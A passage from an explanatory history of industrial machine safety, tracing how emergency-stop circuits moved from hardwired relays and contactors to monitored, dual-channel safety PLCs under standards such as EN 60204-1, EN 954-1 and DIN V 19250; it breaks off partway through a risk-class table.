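# From hardwired relays to safety PLCs: how software was admitted into machine stop circuits

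## Stop circuits, relays and programmable controllers

An emergency stop lets a person who sees danger halt an industrial machine with one press of a red button. For decades, engineers built this function from switches, wires and relays, without software. When programmable controllers took over running machines, the stop circuit stayed separate because nobody could say with much confidence how such a controller would fail. Between the 1980s and 2006, test houses, regulators and standards committees in Germany, Britain and the United States worked out what evidence would be needed to allow software in stop circuits. Machine learning raises the same question again, where training on data rather than a written program determines what the software does.

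ISO 13850, a short standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), specifies what the emergency stop button must do. Its first edition, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (1996), requires the emergency stop to override every other function in every operating mode. The button must latch when pressed and be released by hand, and releasing it must not by itself restart the machine. The standard also treats the emergency stop as a backup for when something goes wrong despite the guards and light barriers that protect people in ordinary running. Those guards depend on the control system too, and the task it performs for them is a safety function, which the third edition, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), defines as one whose failure can immediately increase risk.

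### From button to motor

*Functional safety of machine controls* (Hauke, Schaefer and colleagues, 2019), a handbook from the research institute of the German accident insurers, describes nearly the simplest possible stop circuit. It has a button, a loop of wire and a contactor, which is a heavy-duty relay. The contactor's main contacts sit in the motor's supply lines. Current through the contactor's coil pulls these contacts together against a spring, and the motor runs.

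The loop runs from the control supply through the emergency stop button and the ordinary stop and start buttons to the coil. The contact inside the emergency stop button is "normally closed", meaning closed unless the button is pressed, so the loop carries current whenever the machine is running. Pressing the button opens the contact and cuts the current to the coil. The spring then opens the main contacts, and the motor loses power. The start button needs only a brief push, because a small extra contact on the contactor then bridges it and keeps the loop closed. This extra contact also opens in a stop, so releasing the emergency stop button does not restart the motor.

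The handbook calls this arrangement the closed-circuit current principle. A broken wire, a loose terminal or a failed control supply cuts the current to the coil, just as pressing the button does. If pressing the button instead sent a current to stop the machine, a broken wire could go unnoticed until someone needed the button. The principle does not help when a damaged wire touches a live one and feeds the coil past the button. Designers deal with that fault by earthing the control circuit and protecting the cables.

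ISO requires the stop button to have positive opening, which means that pushing it forces the contacts apart through rigid parts rather than a spring, so even a stuck contact opens. The contactor is the weaker part because it relies on a spring to open.

### Stop categories

Cutting the power is not always the best way to stop a machine. IEC 60204-1, the machine-wiring standard of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), therefore sorts stops by what happens to the power. A category 0 stop cuts it at once. A category 1 stop brakes the machine under power and cuts the power when motion has ended. A category 2 stop brings the machine to rest and leaves the power on. (The control categories of the European standard EN 954-1, which describe how a control system behaves when a part fails, are a different scale.)

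After a category 0 stop, the machine coasts until friction stops it. Automation World's *The Latest on Emergency Stops* (2006) notes that a heavy mechanism may keep moving long enough to make an injury worse, and that its parts can fall out of step with one another. Hauke and colleagues describe a woodworking machine that uses a category 1 stop because its blade would otherwise run on too long. When the operator presses Off, the contactor drops out and an electronic device feeds direct current into the motor windings to brake the motor, for at most ten seconds in their example, before shutting the current off.

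ISO allows category 0 or category 1 for an emergency stop, depending on the machine's risk assessment. It excludes category 2 because the motor still has power, which suits a stamping press that finishes its stroke and waits for the operator. Contacts alone can carry out a category 0 stop, but category 1 needs a device to control the braking, and by the 1990s that device was usually electronic.

### A contact welds shut

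Each time a contactor interrupts a motor current, an arc forms between the separating contacts and melts a little metal. Occasionally the metal fuses the contacts together. If this happens in the simple circuit above, pressing the button still opens the loop and cuts the current to the coil, but the motor keeps running. The operator gets no warning of the fault because the circuit doesn't check whether the contactor has opened.

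A second contactor in series with the first helps, since either one can break the supply. But *Principles for the Design of Safe Control Systems* (2011), an article in the International Labour Organization's encyclopaedia of occupational safety, points out that the machine still stops normally after one contactor welds shut, so nobody repairs it. From then on, only the other contactor can break the supply.

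A safety relay closes this gap by checking the two contactors it drives, using their mechanically linked contacts. Control Design's *NFPA 79* (2003) describes a safety relay as a circuit, whereas an ordinary relay is a device. In each contactor, a rigid link joins the main contacts to a small check contact that is open when the main contacts are closed. If a main contact welds shut, the link holds the check contact open.

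Suppose the first contactor has welded shut. When the operator presses the stop button, both coils lose current, and the second contactor opens and stops the motor. When the operator releases the button and presses start, the safety relay can energise the coils only if current passes through both check contacts, which are wired in series. The check contact on the welded contactor is still open, so the machine stays off until somebody replaces the contactor. The German manufacturer Pilz dates its patent on the first emergency stop relay to 1987.

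The check works only when the contacts switch. If a contactor welds during a long production run, the fault stays undetected until the next stop. Hauke and colleagues analyse a circuit of this kind in which the contactors switch about twice a month, and they add an organisational rule that somebody must press every emergency stop button at least once a year.

### What a programmable controller does instead

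A programmable logic controller, or PLC, is the industrial computer that runs most machines. It works in a repeating scan. First it copies the state of every input (buttons, limit switches, sensors) into memory as ones and zeros. Then the processor goes through the program from the first instruction to the last, using the stored values to compute each output. Finally it writes the results to the output circuits, which switch valves, lamps and contactor coils. One scan typically takes between a few milliseconds and a few tens of milliseconds.

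When an emergency stop is wired through a programmable controller, pressing the button changes a one to a zero in memory instead of directly interrupting the coil current. The motor stops only if the input circuit registers the change, the memory keeps it, the processor carries out the right instructions, the program has no mistake in it, and the output transistor switches off. If the processor hangs halfway through a scan, the outputs may stay as they were, with the motor running.

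The ways a relay fails fit on half a page. Its contacts weld or fail to close, its coil burns out, or its spring breaks. Some failures can even be ruled out. As Hauke and colleagues explain, a relay with no current in its coil has nothing to make its contacts close. An internal fault in a transistor, however, can make it conduct with no signal at its input, and that could start a dangerous movement. Electrical interference that hardly affects a relay can disrupt electronics. Hauke and colleagues add that the makers of complex chips can no longer prove by testing that even a new chip is free of faults.

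Brazendale (1995), writing from the British safety regulator, concluded in *Standards for Computer Control in the Process Sector* that nobody can fully test a whole computer system, because its failure modes are complex, very numerous and not always predictable. A combination of inputs that the designer never tried may therefore occur in service. A controller with 32 on-off inputs has about 4.3 billion input combinations, without counting the different orders in which the inputs can arrive.

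Brazendale also saw a safety gain that bears directly on the weakness of the relay check, because a computer can test critical components automatically and far more often than people could by hand. A contactor's ability to stop the motor can be tested only by stopping it, but Hauke and colleagues note that electronic circuits can switch themselves briefly for a test without disturbing the signals to the machine.

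In the 1990s, according to the ILO Encyclopaedia article on control design, a single ordinary PLC was still not permitted to perform safety functions without additional measures. On simple machines such as lifts, designers used the PLC to run the machine and put the safety functions in a separate chain outside it.

### Random and systematic failure

The welded contact is an example of a random hardware failure, a breakdown through wear or chance. Nobody can say which contactor will weld next, but anyone with records of enough contactors can give a rate. Hauke and colleagues do the sum for their simple circuit. A tenth of contactors of the chosen type fail within 1.3 million switching cycles. Assuming that half of all failures are dangerous doubles the figure, to 2.6 million cycles for a tenth to fail dangerously. The machine starts and stops twice a day and has twelve emergency stops a year,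 which makes 742 cycles. The mean time to a dangerous failure is then

2,600,000 ÷ (0.1 × 742) ≈ 35,000 years.

ISO 13849-1, the standard behind the calculation, caps the mean time to dangerous failure for this circuit at 100 years, or about 1.1 dangerous failures per million hours. For the circuit with a safety relay and two monitored contactors, the handbook gives 0.088 per million hours, roughly a twelfth of that rate. These numbers are partly conventions, as the cap shows, but they are based on something that can be counted.

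A systematic failure comes from a mistake in specification, design, software or maintenance, and it recurs whenever the same conditions do. *Technical Requirements for Safety-Related Systems Based on Electrical, Electronic and Programmable Electronic Devices* (ILO Encyclopaedia, 2011) gives the example of an error in a software specification that makes duplicated parts fail at the same moment. Suppose the specification omits a machine's setting-up mode, and the program does not check the guard switch in that mode. Two controllers running the program will both fail to respond to the switch, and comparing their outputs will show no difference. A second copy of the program therefore does not protect against this fault in the way that a second contactor protects against a welded one. Having another team write the second program may help, but according to the same article it is doubtful how much,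 because most mistakes are already in the specification from which both teams work.

Software does not wear out, so all its failures are systematic in this sense, and their rate can't be calculated from a count of switching cycles. Relay circuits also have systematic failures, since an electrician can miswire any panel. But relay circuits are smaller than programs, and a competent person can check a drawing with a dozen contacts from end to end in an afternoon.

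### Who sets the rules

European law sets goals for machine safety, and technical standards supply the detail. The Machinery Directive of 1989, for example, required control systems to be safe and reliable. Where the European authorities have recognised a standard as "harmonised", a machine builder who follows it gains a presumption of conformity, meaning that inspectors assume the machine meets the legal goals the standard covers. iTeh Standards' *EN ISO 13850:2015*, a catalogue entry for the emergency stop standard, lists the standard as harmonised under the directive's 2006 successor. A builder may take another route but must then show that it is as good, so the standard's wording matters a great deal in practice.

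Committees of national delegates write these standards. The 1996 emergency stop standard began as a European one, EN 418 of 1992, and at least 75 per cent of ISO's voting members had to approve it before it could be adopted worldwide. Some standards cover only one type of machine, such as presses, and these prevail where they conflict with a general standard.

The American system has more separate parts. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace regulator, issues binding rules, mainly for employers. Private bodies publish consensus standards, such as NFPA 79, the National Fire Protection Association's electrical standard for industrial machinery. Testing laboratories examine products and publish lists of those they accept for a stated use, a process called listing. Control Design says, in a summary it admits is rough, that the United States holds employers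 responsible for providing a safe workplace, while Europe holds machine builders responsible for supplying a safe product.

### Why makers wanted software

By the late 1990s nearly every machine had a PLC, and many also had a separate hardwired safety system. According to Control Design, this second system added to the cost of parts and maintenance and was another source of breakdowns. Changing it meant rewiring, and Vince Gunkel of the machine-tool builder Heller told the magazine that changing a program was much easier than rewiring a whole work cell.

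Another complaint was that faults were hard to find. When ten guard switches are wired in series, an electrician can tell from an open loop that one of them has opened, but not which one. A controller that reads each switch separately can identify the open door.

The largest benefit of programmable controllers was probably the partial stop. Christopher (2006), in *Machine Safety Update*, quotes Pat Mosher, a controls engineer at a General Motors truck plant, on what happens when somebody breaks the beam of a light curtain at a bad moment. A hardwired system typically cuts power to much of the machine, and the crew then has to return the tooling to its home position, scrap the spoiled parts and restart the sequence. A programmable system can remove power from the dangerous movement alone while the rest of the line keeps running. Relays can also divide a line into zones, but each zone needs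 its own duplicated circuit, and Mosher found that the added complexity was often not worth it.

Most of the people who praise programmable safety in these two trade articles sell it or had already bought it, and neither article gives a measured saving. Their reasons for adopting it are still plausible, but not everyone considered easy changes a benefit. Tom Tomack, who ran electrical engineering at a maker of packaging machines, told Control Design that his company tended to stay with relays, partly because a program can be changed without authorisation, while a relay circuit cannot be altered from outside.

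## The European preference for hardwired emergency stops in the 1990s

Tomack's company kept its relays by choice. European machine builders in the 1990s also had to consider clause 12.3.5 of EN 60204-1:1993, the European edition of the machine-wiring standard, which encouraged them to use relays for the emergency stop but did not at first forbid software. Gaskill (1994), who worked at the Health and Safety Executive, the British safety regulator, described the clause in *Safety of programmable machinery and the EC directive*.

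The clause advised builders not to rely on the correct operation of a single programmable channel, meaning the only path from button to motor. It stated a preference for hardwired electromechanical parts in emergency stops. Builders who used programmable equipment for the stop anyway had to take further measures, such as redundancy (a second channel that can stop the machine if the first fails) or diversity (channels of different design, so that one mistake is less likely to defeat both).

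The 1993 text therefore combined a preference for hardwired emergency stops with a binding condition that a PLC could not work alone. Builders could still use a PLC backed by a relay circuit, or by a second and different controller, if they could justify it.

Using a PLC in a stop circuit was hard to justify. In 1994 Gaskill knew of no European standard in preparation that dealt directly with complex programmable safety systems, so a builder had little to judge the added measures against. Usually nobody outside the company checked the justification either. Under the Machinery Directive the builder signed a declaration of conformity and, for ten years after making the last machine, had to be able to produce a technical file showing how the design met the legal requirements. Only certain listed machines with particular risks needed an outside examiner, and most automatic machinery was not on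 the list. A builder who used hardwired parts had followed the standard's own preference and had little to explain, while one who used a PLC had to argue the case in writing and sign it. This extra work probably did as much to keep relays in stop circuits as the wording of the clause.

The fourth edition of IEC 60204-1, published in October 1997, replaced the 1992 edition. It appears to have turned the preference for hardwired electromechanical parts into a requirement for category 0 emergency stops, with no electronic logic allowed in the path. For other safety-related stops it seems to have kept the preference. This split makes engineering sense because only a category 1 stop needs a device to control the braking. The foreword lists seven differences in national practice, most of them about wire colours, wire sizes and supply conditions. One is that the United States accepted emergency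 stop buttons that do not latch, provided there was a separate reset device. None concerned programmable equipment. NFPA 79 had a matching rule until 2002, and the IEC relaxed its own in 2005.

### Why one programmable channel was not enough

Gaskill described programmable controllers as reliable and able to do far more than hardwired controls. But nobody could show that a given controller was safe, and Gaskill gave three reasons for this.

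A programmable system has so many failure modes that engineers cannot identify them all, let alone test how each would affect the machine. It may also contain design faults, especially in software, that make the machine behave unexpectedly and perhaps dangerously, and nobody can predict when or where such a fault will appear. The technology was also changing too fast to build up a track record that would give people confidence in it.

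Years of use could remedy only the lack of an operating record. A controller that its maker left unchanged for ten years would build up a record, much as relays had. But a long record does not reduce the number of ways a controller can fail, and it reveals a design fault only if the conditions that trigger the fault have occurred.

Most machines with programmable control already had extensive self-checks, and Gaskill accepted that these improved safety. But when the checks run in the same single channel as the stop function, a fault in that channel may also affect the checks.

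British manufacturers had mostly avoided the problem by fencing in their computer-controlled machines, so that a control fault hurt nobody. Gaskill was writing for the construction industry, where this often fails because builders cannot easily fence off a portable machine on a site that contractors and members of the public may enter. Gaskill considered a "virtual guard" that would sense people near the machine, for instance by image recognition, but objected that such a sensor is itself a complex system whose integrity might be as hard to assess as the machine's. For machines that work alongside people, Gaskill saw no alternative to ensuring that the control system always operates correctly.

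Even a fence depends on the control system, because its gate has a switch wired into that system. The draft European standard for industrial robots therefore required safety functions, including emergency stops and guard interlocks, to keep working after the failure of any single component, whether electric, electronic, mechanical, pneumatic or hydraulic. EN 954-1 developed this idea into a general scale of resistance to faults.

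### The categories of EN 954-1

European committees adopted EN 954-1 in early 1996, after nearly eight years of work by people from more than ten countries. The standard had no national or European predecessor, according to *Categories for Safety-related Control Systems in Accordance with EN 954-1* (Kleinbreuer, Kreutzkampf and colleagues, 1999). These researchers worked at the BIA, as the German accident insurers' research institute was then known, and could draw on nearly twenty years of its testing experience.

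The standard sorts the safety-related parts of a control system into five categories, according to how well they withstand faults and what they do when a fault occurs. Each safety function has its own category, so one machine may need category 1 for one function and category 4 for another. The same categories apply to relays, electronics, computers, hydraulics and pneumatics.

| Category | What the designer must do | What a fault can then do |
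|---|---|---|
| B | Choose and assemble parts to the relevant standards, so that they withstand the expected stresses | Disable the safety function |
| 1 | Meet B, and use well-tried components and well-tried safety principles | Disable the safety function, but with lower probability than in B |
| 2 | Meet B, use well-tried principles, and have the machine's control system check the safety function at suitable intervals | Disable the safety function until the next check, which reveals the loss |
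| 3 | Meet B, use well-tried principles, and make sure that no single fault disables the safety function; detect single faults whenever reasonably practicable | A single fault leaves the function working, but undetected faults can add up and disable it |
| 4 | Meet B, use well-tried principles, and make sure that no single fault disables the safety function; detect each fault by the next demand, or else make sure that accumulated faults do not disable it | The function keeps working |

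A stop circuit with one button and one contactor belongs in category 1 because both parts count as well-tried, but a welded contact still disables the stop. With two contactors in series, the stop still works after one welds, but nobody finds out about the fault without a check. Kleinbreuer and colleagues name reading linked relay contacts as a typical practicable check, so a circuit that omits it would have trouble meeting category 3. A safety relay that reads these contacts and blocks the next start if one has welded can reach category 3 or 4, provided the rest of the circuit meets the same standard.

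The requirements for category 2, in the middle of the scale, were less settled. The BIA had always demanded a second, independent way of cutting the power when the check found a fault. The final text of the standard accepted a warning instead if the control system could not bring about a safe state, for example because a contact had welded. Kleinbreuer and colleagues objected that the standard also required the machine to stay in a safe state until someone repaired the fault, which a warning lamp cannot ensure. They wanted the committee to remove the contradiction before anyone relied on the weaker requirement.

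Under EN 954-1, a PLC working alone could reach only category B, in which a fault may disable the stop and the designer need take no special safety measures. It could not meet category 1, because no electronic component counted as well-tried. Category 2 required that no single fault could defeat both the safety function and the device that tests it, and Kleinbreuer and colleagues cite putting both in a single PLC as an example of what not to do. Categories 3 and 4 required the function to survive any single fault, which a single processor could not guarantee. EN 954-1 thus had much the same effect as clause 12.3.5, although it did not single out programmable equipment. Two controllers that monitored each other, or one controller with a separate shut-off path, could reach higher categories.

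A single relay circuit started at category 1 rather than category B. The wiring standard already prescribed most of the well-tried principles for electromechanical controls, so the BIA treated the two categories as identical for that technology and printed no examples of relay circuits in category B.

### Well-tried components

A component counts as well-tried if engineers have used it widely and successfully in similar applications, or if its maker has built and verified it using principles that show it is suitable and reliable for safety work. The BIA's electrical list includes fuses, contactors, emergency stop buttons that force their contacts open, terminals inside a cabinet and properly installed wiring. Whether a particular component is acceptable still depends on the application.

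Hydraulic and pneumatic valves had a weaker claim to be well-tried because nobody had yet specified the features such a valve must have. Only valve makers and users could nominate one, case by case, from their own experience. For electronics and computing, Kleinbreuer and colleagues stated that no well-tried components were known "at the present time". A record of fault-free operating hours could count as evidence against design faults, but they held that this did not make a module well-tried, because its rate of random failure must also be very low.

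Software therefore had two obstacles to overcome, while the contactor had overcome one decades earlier. The lists of faults that testers used help explain this difference.

### Faults a designer may ignore

A rule that no single fault may disable the stop cannot be applied until people agree on which faults to consider. By the late 1980s, the BIA had published a list of faults to consider for electrical components in its handbook, partly to give designers a firm basis for their work and partly to keep test houses from reaching different verdicts on the same device.

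The list could not include every possible fault. A railway catalogue that the BIA worked from described 51 types of fault for a single transistor, and the institute called the number for large integrated circuits astronomically high. If testers had to assume every conceivable fault, testing would be impossible, and in many cases so would building a safe control. Each entry therefore gives the faults that a tester must assume, followed by a part called fault exclusion, which sets out the conditions under which the tester may rule some of them out.

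The BIA accepted three grounds for excluding a fault. Some faults are physically impossible, such as a large increase in the capacitance of a capacitor. Generally recognised engineering practice rules out others, as with relay contacts that a rigid link forces to move together. The remaining exclusions are compromises between risk and cost, and hold only where the risk is relatively low. A short circuit between wires in an external cable may fall into this group.

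A tester assessing the switch on a guard door must assume that its contact may fail to close, which merely keeps the machine from running, or fail to open, which is dangerous because the control system would then register an open door as closed. But if the switch has positive opening, so that the door itself forces the contact apart, the tester may exclude failure to open. The same exclusion covers an emergency stop button with a rigid connection between button and contact, provided that no loose part can bridge the contact. The designer can therefore rely on one such contact even in category 3, where no single fault may disable the safety function.

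The exclusion has limits, because the plunger of the door switch might break or the switch might work loose, so that the door no longer moves the contact. The BIA allowed testers to ignore these faults only in installations of relatively low risk where the switch was firmly fixed. For other machines the designer had to add a safeguard, such as a second switch that works the opposite way.

The tester must assume that a relay contact may weld. If the relay has linked contacts, however, the tester may exclude the case in which a normally open and a normally closed contact of that relay are closed at the same time. The safety relay depends on this exclusion, because if the link could fail, a closed check contact would not show that the main contacts were open.

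The list allows no fault exclusions for transistors or microprocessors. In a transistor, any two connections may short together, and any one may break. The microprocessor entry names few specific faults. Instead, the tester must assume that the chip may fail wholly or in part, that the failure may alter its logic or appear only with certain sequences of bits, and that both the hardware and the stored program may contain undiscovered faults. The accompanying note describes a worst case in which the self-tests run correctly and the processor still produces wrong results, which is a precise version of Gaskill's doubt about self-checks in a single channel.

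Kleinbreuer and colleagues include an example of testers applying such a list to a light grid, a set of beams that stops the machine when a hand or finger interrupts one of them. The tester starts with two undetected faults already present, then considers short circuits between the pins of one chip that selects the transmitters. Most of these short circuits make the output relays drop out and the machine stop, which is the safe result. However, short circuits between two particular pairs of pins cause two transmitters to switch on together. This leaves a gap in the grid that the device does not detect, and a finger could pass through unnoticed. The only countermeasure on the form is that a user might see the fault in time and shut the machine down.

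Testers stop at the third fault because, in the BIA's experience, they could disregard any further ones, whatever the technology. This method works for a small chip, where a tester can go through the possible pairs of pins. A tester cannot check a processor this way, so the BIA recommended treating a complex component as a block and assuming the most dangerous output it could produce. Under that assumption, only something outside the block can stop the machine.

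### What a relay's record proved

The case for relays rested partly on experience. Relay design changes slowly, so failure records from relays in service help predict how new ones will fail. Records from older processors are much less useful for predicting failures in a new processor, and records from earlier programs are even less useful for a new program written for a particular machine.

Long use did not settle whether a contactor counts as well-tried when it has to open. Kleinbreuer and colleagues admit to "some controversy" on this point and agree that nobody can exclude a failure to open, since contacts do weld. They still classify the contactor as well-tried, because otherwise the common arrangement of a guard switch and one power contactor would drop to category B, which would contradict many years of practical experience. They cite that experience but give no failure figures. The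 argument is reasonable if the circuits really had served well, but it relies on accepted practice, which electronics, as a newcomer, did not have.

A component's record also doesn't show whether the circuit was designed correctly. A contactor may open reliably for thirty years and still not stop a shaft, if the designer forgot that a second motor drives it too. The small size of relay circuits protected people against such mistakes.

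EN 954-1 "barely mentioned" such systematic faults, Kleinbreuer and colleagues write. In categories 3 and 4 it told designers to take account of common mode faults, which defeat all channels at once, and for category 4 it gave diversity and special tests as examples of remedies. Yet the institute's own analysis of microprocessor-controlled safety devices pointed to systematic faults as the main concern. When such a device failed, the cause was more often an operating condition the programmer had not allowed for than a random component failure. Changes to the program during maintenance could also have side effects that nobody noticed at first.

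The safety categories describe what happens when a part breaks, which was the main concern with relays but a smaller one with programs. This leaves a serious gap. Two identical controllers running the same program can survive every part failure that a tester simulates, and so appear to meet category 3, even though they share any mistake in the program.

Kleinbreuer and colleagues argue in partial defence that many of the basic principles that apply in every category help to prevent systematic faults. For computers, their tables include structured programming, few interruptions to the program's fixed sequence, protection against unauthorised changes, and a watchdog, which is a timer that puts the system into a defined state if the program stops resetting it. These precautions are sensible, but a watchdog that detects a hung program cannot detect one that runs on time and does the wrong thing.

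The preference for hardwired stops was sounder than some of the reasons given for it. A relay circuit outside the PLC is a thorough form of diversity because it shares no program with the PLC, so a programming mistake cannot stop it from cutting the power. This is true whether or not anyone has measured how often relays fail. But the preference was no help to a builder who wanted the program itself to carry out the stop and needed to know what evidence would be enough.

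The BIA drew on a German prestandard on computers in safety systems and on the draft that became IEC 61508. Both specified measures to avoid mistakes in specifying, writing and changing a program, as well as measures to control faults in operation. The prestandard specified more effective measures for higher risks. Kleinbreuer and colleagues published a table matching these levels of effectiveness to the five categories of EN 954-1, so that designers could look up the precautions that standard had left out.

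## German test houses and microprocessors in press controls

The German prestandard grew out of a handbook, *Microcomputers in Safety Technique*, which Hölscher and Rader published in 1984. It is usually called the TÜV handbook, after the inspection associations (Technische Überwachungsvereine) that test and certify lifts, boilers and other equipment in Germany. The handbook set out what makers of microprocessor controls should build in and how to demonstrate that it worked, nine years before EN 60204-1 gave preference to hardwired emergency stops.

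Wagner (1990), who worked at one of these associations, TÜV Bavaria, described the scheme in *Structural Design of Safety-Related Microprocessor Based Process Control Systems*. Hölscher and Rader sorted equipment into five safety classes, starting from the existing rules for each kind. Class 1, the strictest, covered press controls and train signalling. Class 2 covered lifts and escalators, class 3 covered traffic signals and the electrical equipment of furnaces, and class 4 covered cableways and medical electrical equipment. Class 5 covered household appliances, paper shredders and powered gates.

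For each class, the handbook listed technical measures for two designs, either a single processor with a monitoring circuit or two processors working side by side. It also described how well each measure dealt with different causes of faults and which tests would demonstrate safety. A company that wanted to use a microprocessor in a press control could therefore look up roughly what an examiner would expect.

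Some standards for specific equipment were moving in the same direction. The furnace standard DIN VDE 0116 treated the hardwired and programmed parts of the safety equipment separately, and called for evidence that the software was safe. Wagner counts it among the first such standards to deal with the basic problems of software development.

The clearest evidence that microprocessors were used comes from paper guillotines, which are about as dangerous to the hands as presses. A guillotine clamps and cuts a thick stack of paper, and the operator reaches under the blade between cuts. The ILO Encyclopaedia's *Safety-Related Applications* (2011), an article written in the 1990s, reports that multichannel microcomputers controlled nearly all the larger modern guillotines. Safeguard programs of this period ran from about a thousand to several tens of thousands of instructions, and programmers wrote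 most of them in assembly language, the processor's own instructions in readable form.

### One fault at a time

The examiners needed a rule about which failures a design had to survive. According to Wagner, safety engineers commonly required that a single fault not lead to a dangerous state. This rule assumes that two independent faults do not occur at the same moment, and it treats any faults that the first one causes as part of the first. But a harmless first fault may go unnoticed, and then the designer has to expect a second.

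Two time limits follow from this. If the machine's ordinary control fails while the protection still works, the protection must detect the problem and act before the machine becomes dangerous. On a press, it may have only a fraction of a second to stop the tool before the tool reaches a hand.

If the protection fails while the ordinary control is intact, the press still runs normally, but it would not stop if the control failed as well. The fault in the protection must therefore be found well before a second fault is likely. Wagner recommends finding and responding to it within a tenth of the average time to the next independent fault.

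If the ordinary control of a press fails once in ten years on average, a fault in the protection that stays hidden for a year leaves about one chance in ten that the control will fail during that year with nothing to stop the press. If a self-test finds the fault within an hour, the chance falls to about one in 88,000. A year is a tenth of the average interval between failures, so a design could meet Wagner's recommendation and still leave a considerable risk. He offers the tenth as a rule of thumb and does not derive it. In practice, the rule made designers state how long each fault could stay hidden, which in a relay circuit often depended on how frequently the machine happened to stop.

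The rule also affects how designers assign functions. If one processor both runs the press and protects the operator, a single fault may start a dangerous movement and disable the protection against it. Wagner concludes that the two functions must be separate unless the designer takes additional measures.

### One processor with a monitor

The ILO Encyclopaedia describes an accident that shows what can happen without such measures. A worker at a computer-controlled punching machine used the "programmed stop" to clear waste from the tool area. Apparently only the software kept the machine stopped, and the push rod started moving while the worker's hands were inside, causing severe injuries. Investigators found no error in the program and could not reproduce the movement. Other machines of the same type had behaved similarly, and electromagnetic interference is the plausible cause, according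 to the article.

The single-processor design in Wagner's paper adds an independent path. It works as follows:

1. The processor reads the stop button and the guards, runs its program, and switches off its own output when the machine should stop.
2. Alongside this work it tests itself in a repeating cycle. The tests cover its instructions and registers (the small stores it calculates with), the working memory, the program memory, the timers, and the input and output paths.
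3. The program regularly resets a watchdog timer, which runs from a separate clock, so that a stopped or slow processor clock cannot hold up the timer too.
4. If the reset does not arrive on time, the watchdog shuts the machine down through a second path that does not depend on the processor.
5. At intervals the processor and the monitoring circuit test each other, including both shutdown paths. A watchdog that could no longer cut the power would otherwise go unnoticed until the processor failed.

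The program can also check that its parts run in the right order and that values stay within sensible limits. But Wagner considered the design suitable only for machines with low safety requirements and a clearly defined safe state. A faulty processor may still reset the watchdog on time, and the self-tests run on that same processor.

Builders could also use relays around an ordinary PLC as the independent path. Kleinbreuer and colleagues show a two-hand control built this way, in which the operator must hold down one button with each hand to start a movement. The movement needs both the PLC's output and a separate relay. If the output switches on by mistake, the relay drops out when the operator releases a button and stays out, so the next press does not start the machine. The circuit reaches category 3 with one processor because the relay does not depend on the program.

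### Two processors with a comparator

In the two-channel design, two processors carry out the same tasks and each sends its result to a comparator. If the results differ, the comparator shuts the press down. It cannot identify which processor is wrong, but this does not matter because a stopped press is safe either way.

The comparator can fail too, so its failure must stop the machine. Kleinbreuer and colleagues describe a circuit in which a separate clock generates a steady train of pulses, and the comparator passes them on only while the two results match. The machine may move only while the pulses arrive and both channels permit it. If the comparator's output sticks on or off, the pulses cease and the machine stops. This resembles the closed-circuit principle of the simple stop loop, but here the safe signal has to keep changing.

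Comparing the channels quickly reveals faults in signals that change often, but not in those that rarely change. The input from an emergency stop button may stay at one for months. If that input sticks at one in the first channel, both channels still read one and the comparator detects no difference. If the same fault later occurs in the second channel, the button no longer works. Wagner therefore requires separate tests for static signals, although he allows the self-tests in a two-channel system to be less extensive than in a single-channel one.

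A light barrier in the collection by Kleinbreuer and colleagues shows how to test a static signal. When the operator presses the start key, the controller briefly switches off the lamp that sends the beam, to simulate a hand interrupting the beam. If the receiver does not react, the machine must not start.

### A stop demand inside a safety PLC

Kleinbreuer and colleagues also describe the inside of a complete, unnamed safety PLC for category 4. Its two identical central processors run the same safety program, exchange results over an optical fibre, compare them, and synchronise every five milliseconds.

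The emergency stop button has two contacts, wired to duplicate inputs, and the controller sends test signals along the wires to detect short circuits. While the machine runs, both inputs read one. When the operator presses the button, the contacts open and both inputs change to zero. The two contacts never open at exactly the same instant, so the designer sets a short period during which the inputs may differ. Each processor runs the emergency stop block, a ready-made section of program, and computes that its output should be off. Two redundant contactors then open and cut power to the motor, and the controller reads their check contacts. The block's guaranteed maximum reaction time is 14 milliseconds with the controller's own inputs and outputs, or 135 milliseconds with external modules.

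Suppose the memory bit holding the state of the button is stuck at one in the first channel. While nobody presses the button, the bit should be one anyway, so comparing the channels does not reveal the fault. The memory test can find it by moving a single zero through a row of ones, then a single one through a row of zeros, and reading the memory back, because the stuck bit still reads one when it should read zero. The controller runs all its tests in small slices between its other tasks and completes them within an hour. When it finds a fault, both channels switch off all their outputs in less than 10 milliseconds.

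If the operator presses the button before the test reaches the stuck bit, the first processor still has a one in memory and leaves its output on. The second has a zero and switches its output off, so its contactor drops out and the motor stops. The comparison now shows a difference, and the controller switches off the outputs of both channels. The stop would fail only if the matching bit in the second channel also stuck before the test found the first.

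A mistake in the program, by contrast, can go undetected. Suppose the press has an inching mode, in which the tool moves a little at a time while a setter adjusts it, and the programmer has written a jump that skips the emergency stop block in this mode. When the setter presses the emergency stop button, both inputs change to zero, but both processors skip the block and leave their outputs on, so the motor keeps running. The processors' results agree. The memory test passes because every memory cell works, and the checksum is correct because the stored program is exactly what the programmer loaded. Both processors also reset their watchdogs on time.

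Kleinbreuer and colleagues describe features of the safety PLC that make such errors less likely. Users cannot modify the emergency stop block, so they only have to assign its inputs and outputs and call it correctly. The controller will not start if an output configured as duplicated has only single wiring. After a change, it compares the new safety program with the old one and marks every difference for review.

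That last feature addresses a common problem. The ILO Encyclopaedia describes a German laboratory that measured alcohol in blood serum and had to divide the result by 1.2 to get the legal value. Staff removed the division for a comparison exercise in 1984, and somebody later put in a multiplication instead. The laboratory produced about 1,500 wrong values before March 1985, some of which could have led to lorry drivers losing their licences.

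For each group of signals, the user still chooses what the controller does after detecting a fault. The options include keeping the old value or treating the defective signal as a one. Either may make sense for some signals, but for a normally closed emergency stop button, both would make the controller carry on as if nobody had pressed it.

A second channel of a different design offers better protection against program errors. Kleinbreuer and colleagues give an example with a microprocessor in one channel and fixed logic chips in the other. They recommend this arrangement against systematic hardware failures, but it should also catch the mistaken jump, since the fixed logic has no program. It would not catch a mistake in a specification shared by both channels. The two channels also work at different speeds, so the comparator has to tolerate brief differences between them.

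### From lists of machines to classes of risk

The handbook assigned classes to named types of equipment, so a new kind of machine had no class until somebody assigned one. In January 1989 the German standards institute, DIN, published the prestandard DIN V 19250, which bases the class on risk. The class depends on how severe the harm would be, how often people are in the danger area, whether they could avoid the harm, and how likely the event is without the protection. A chart converts these four factors into one of eight requirement classes. Class 8 is the strictest, the reverse of the handbook's numbering.

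| Possible harm | Time in the danger area | Avoiding the harm | Event relatively likely | Low likelihood | Very low likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slight injury | Any | Any | 1 | – | – |
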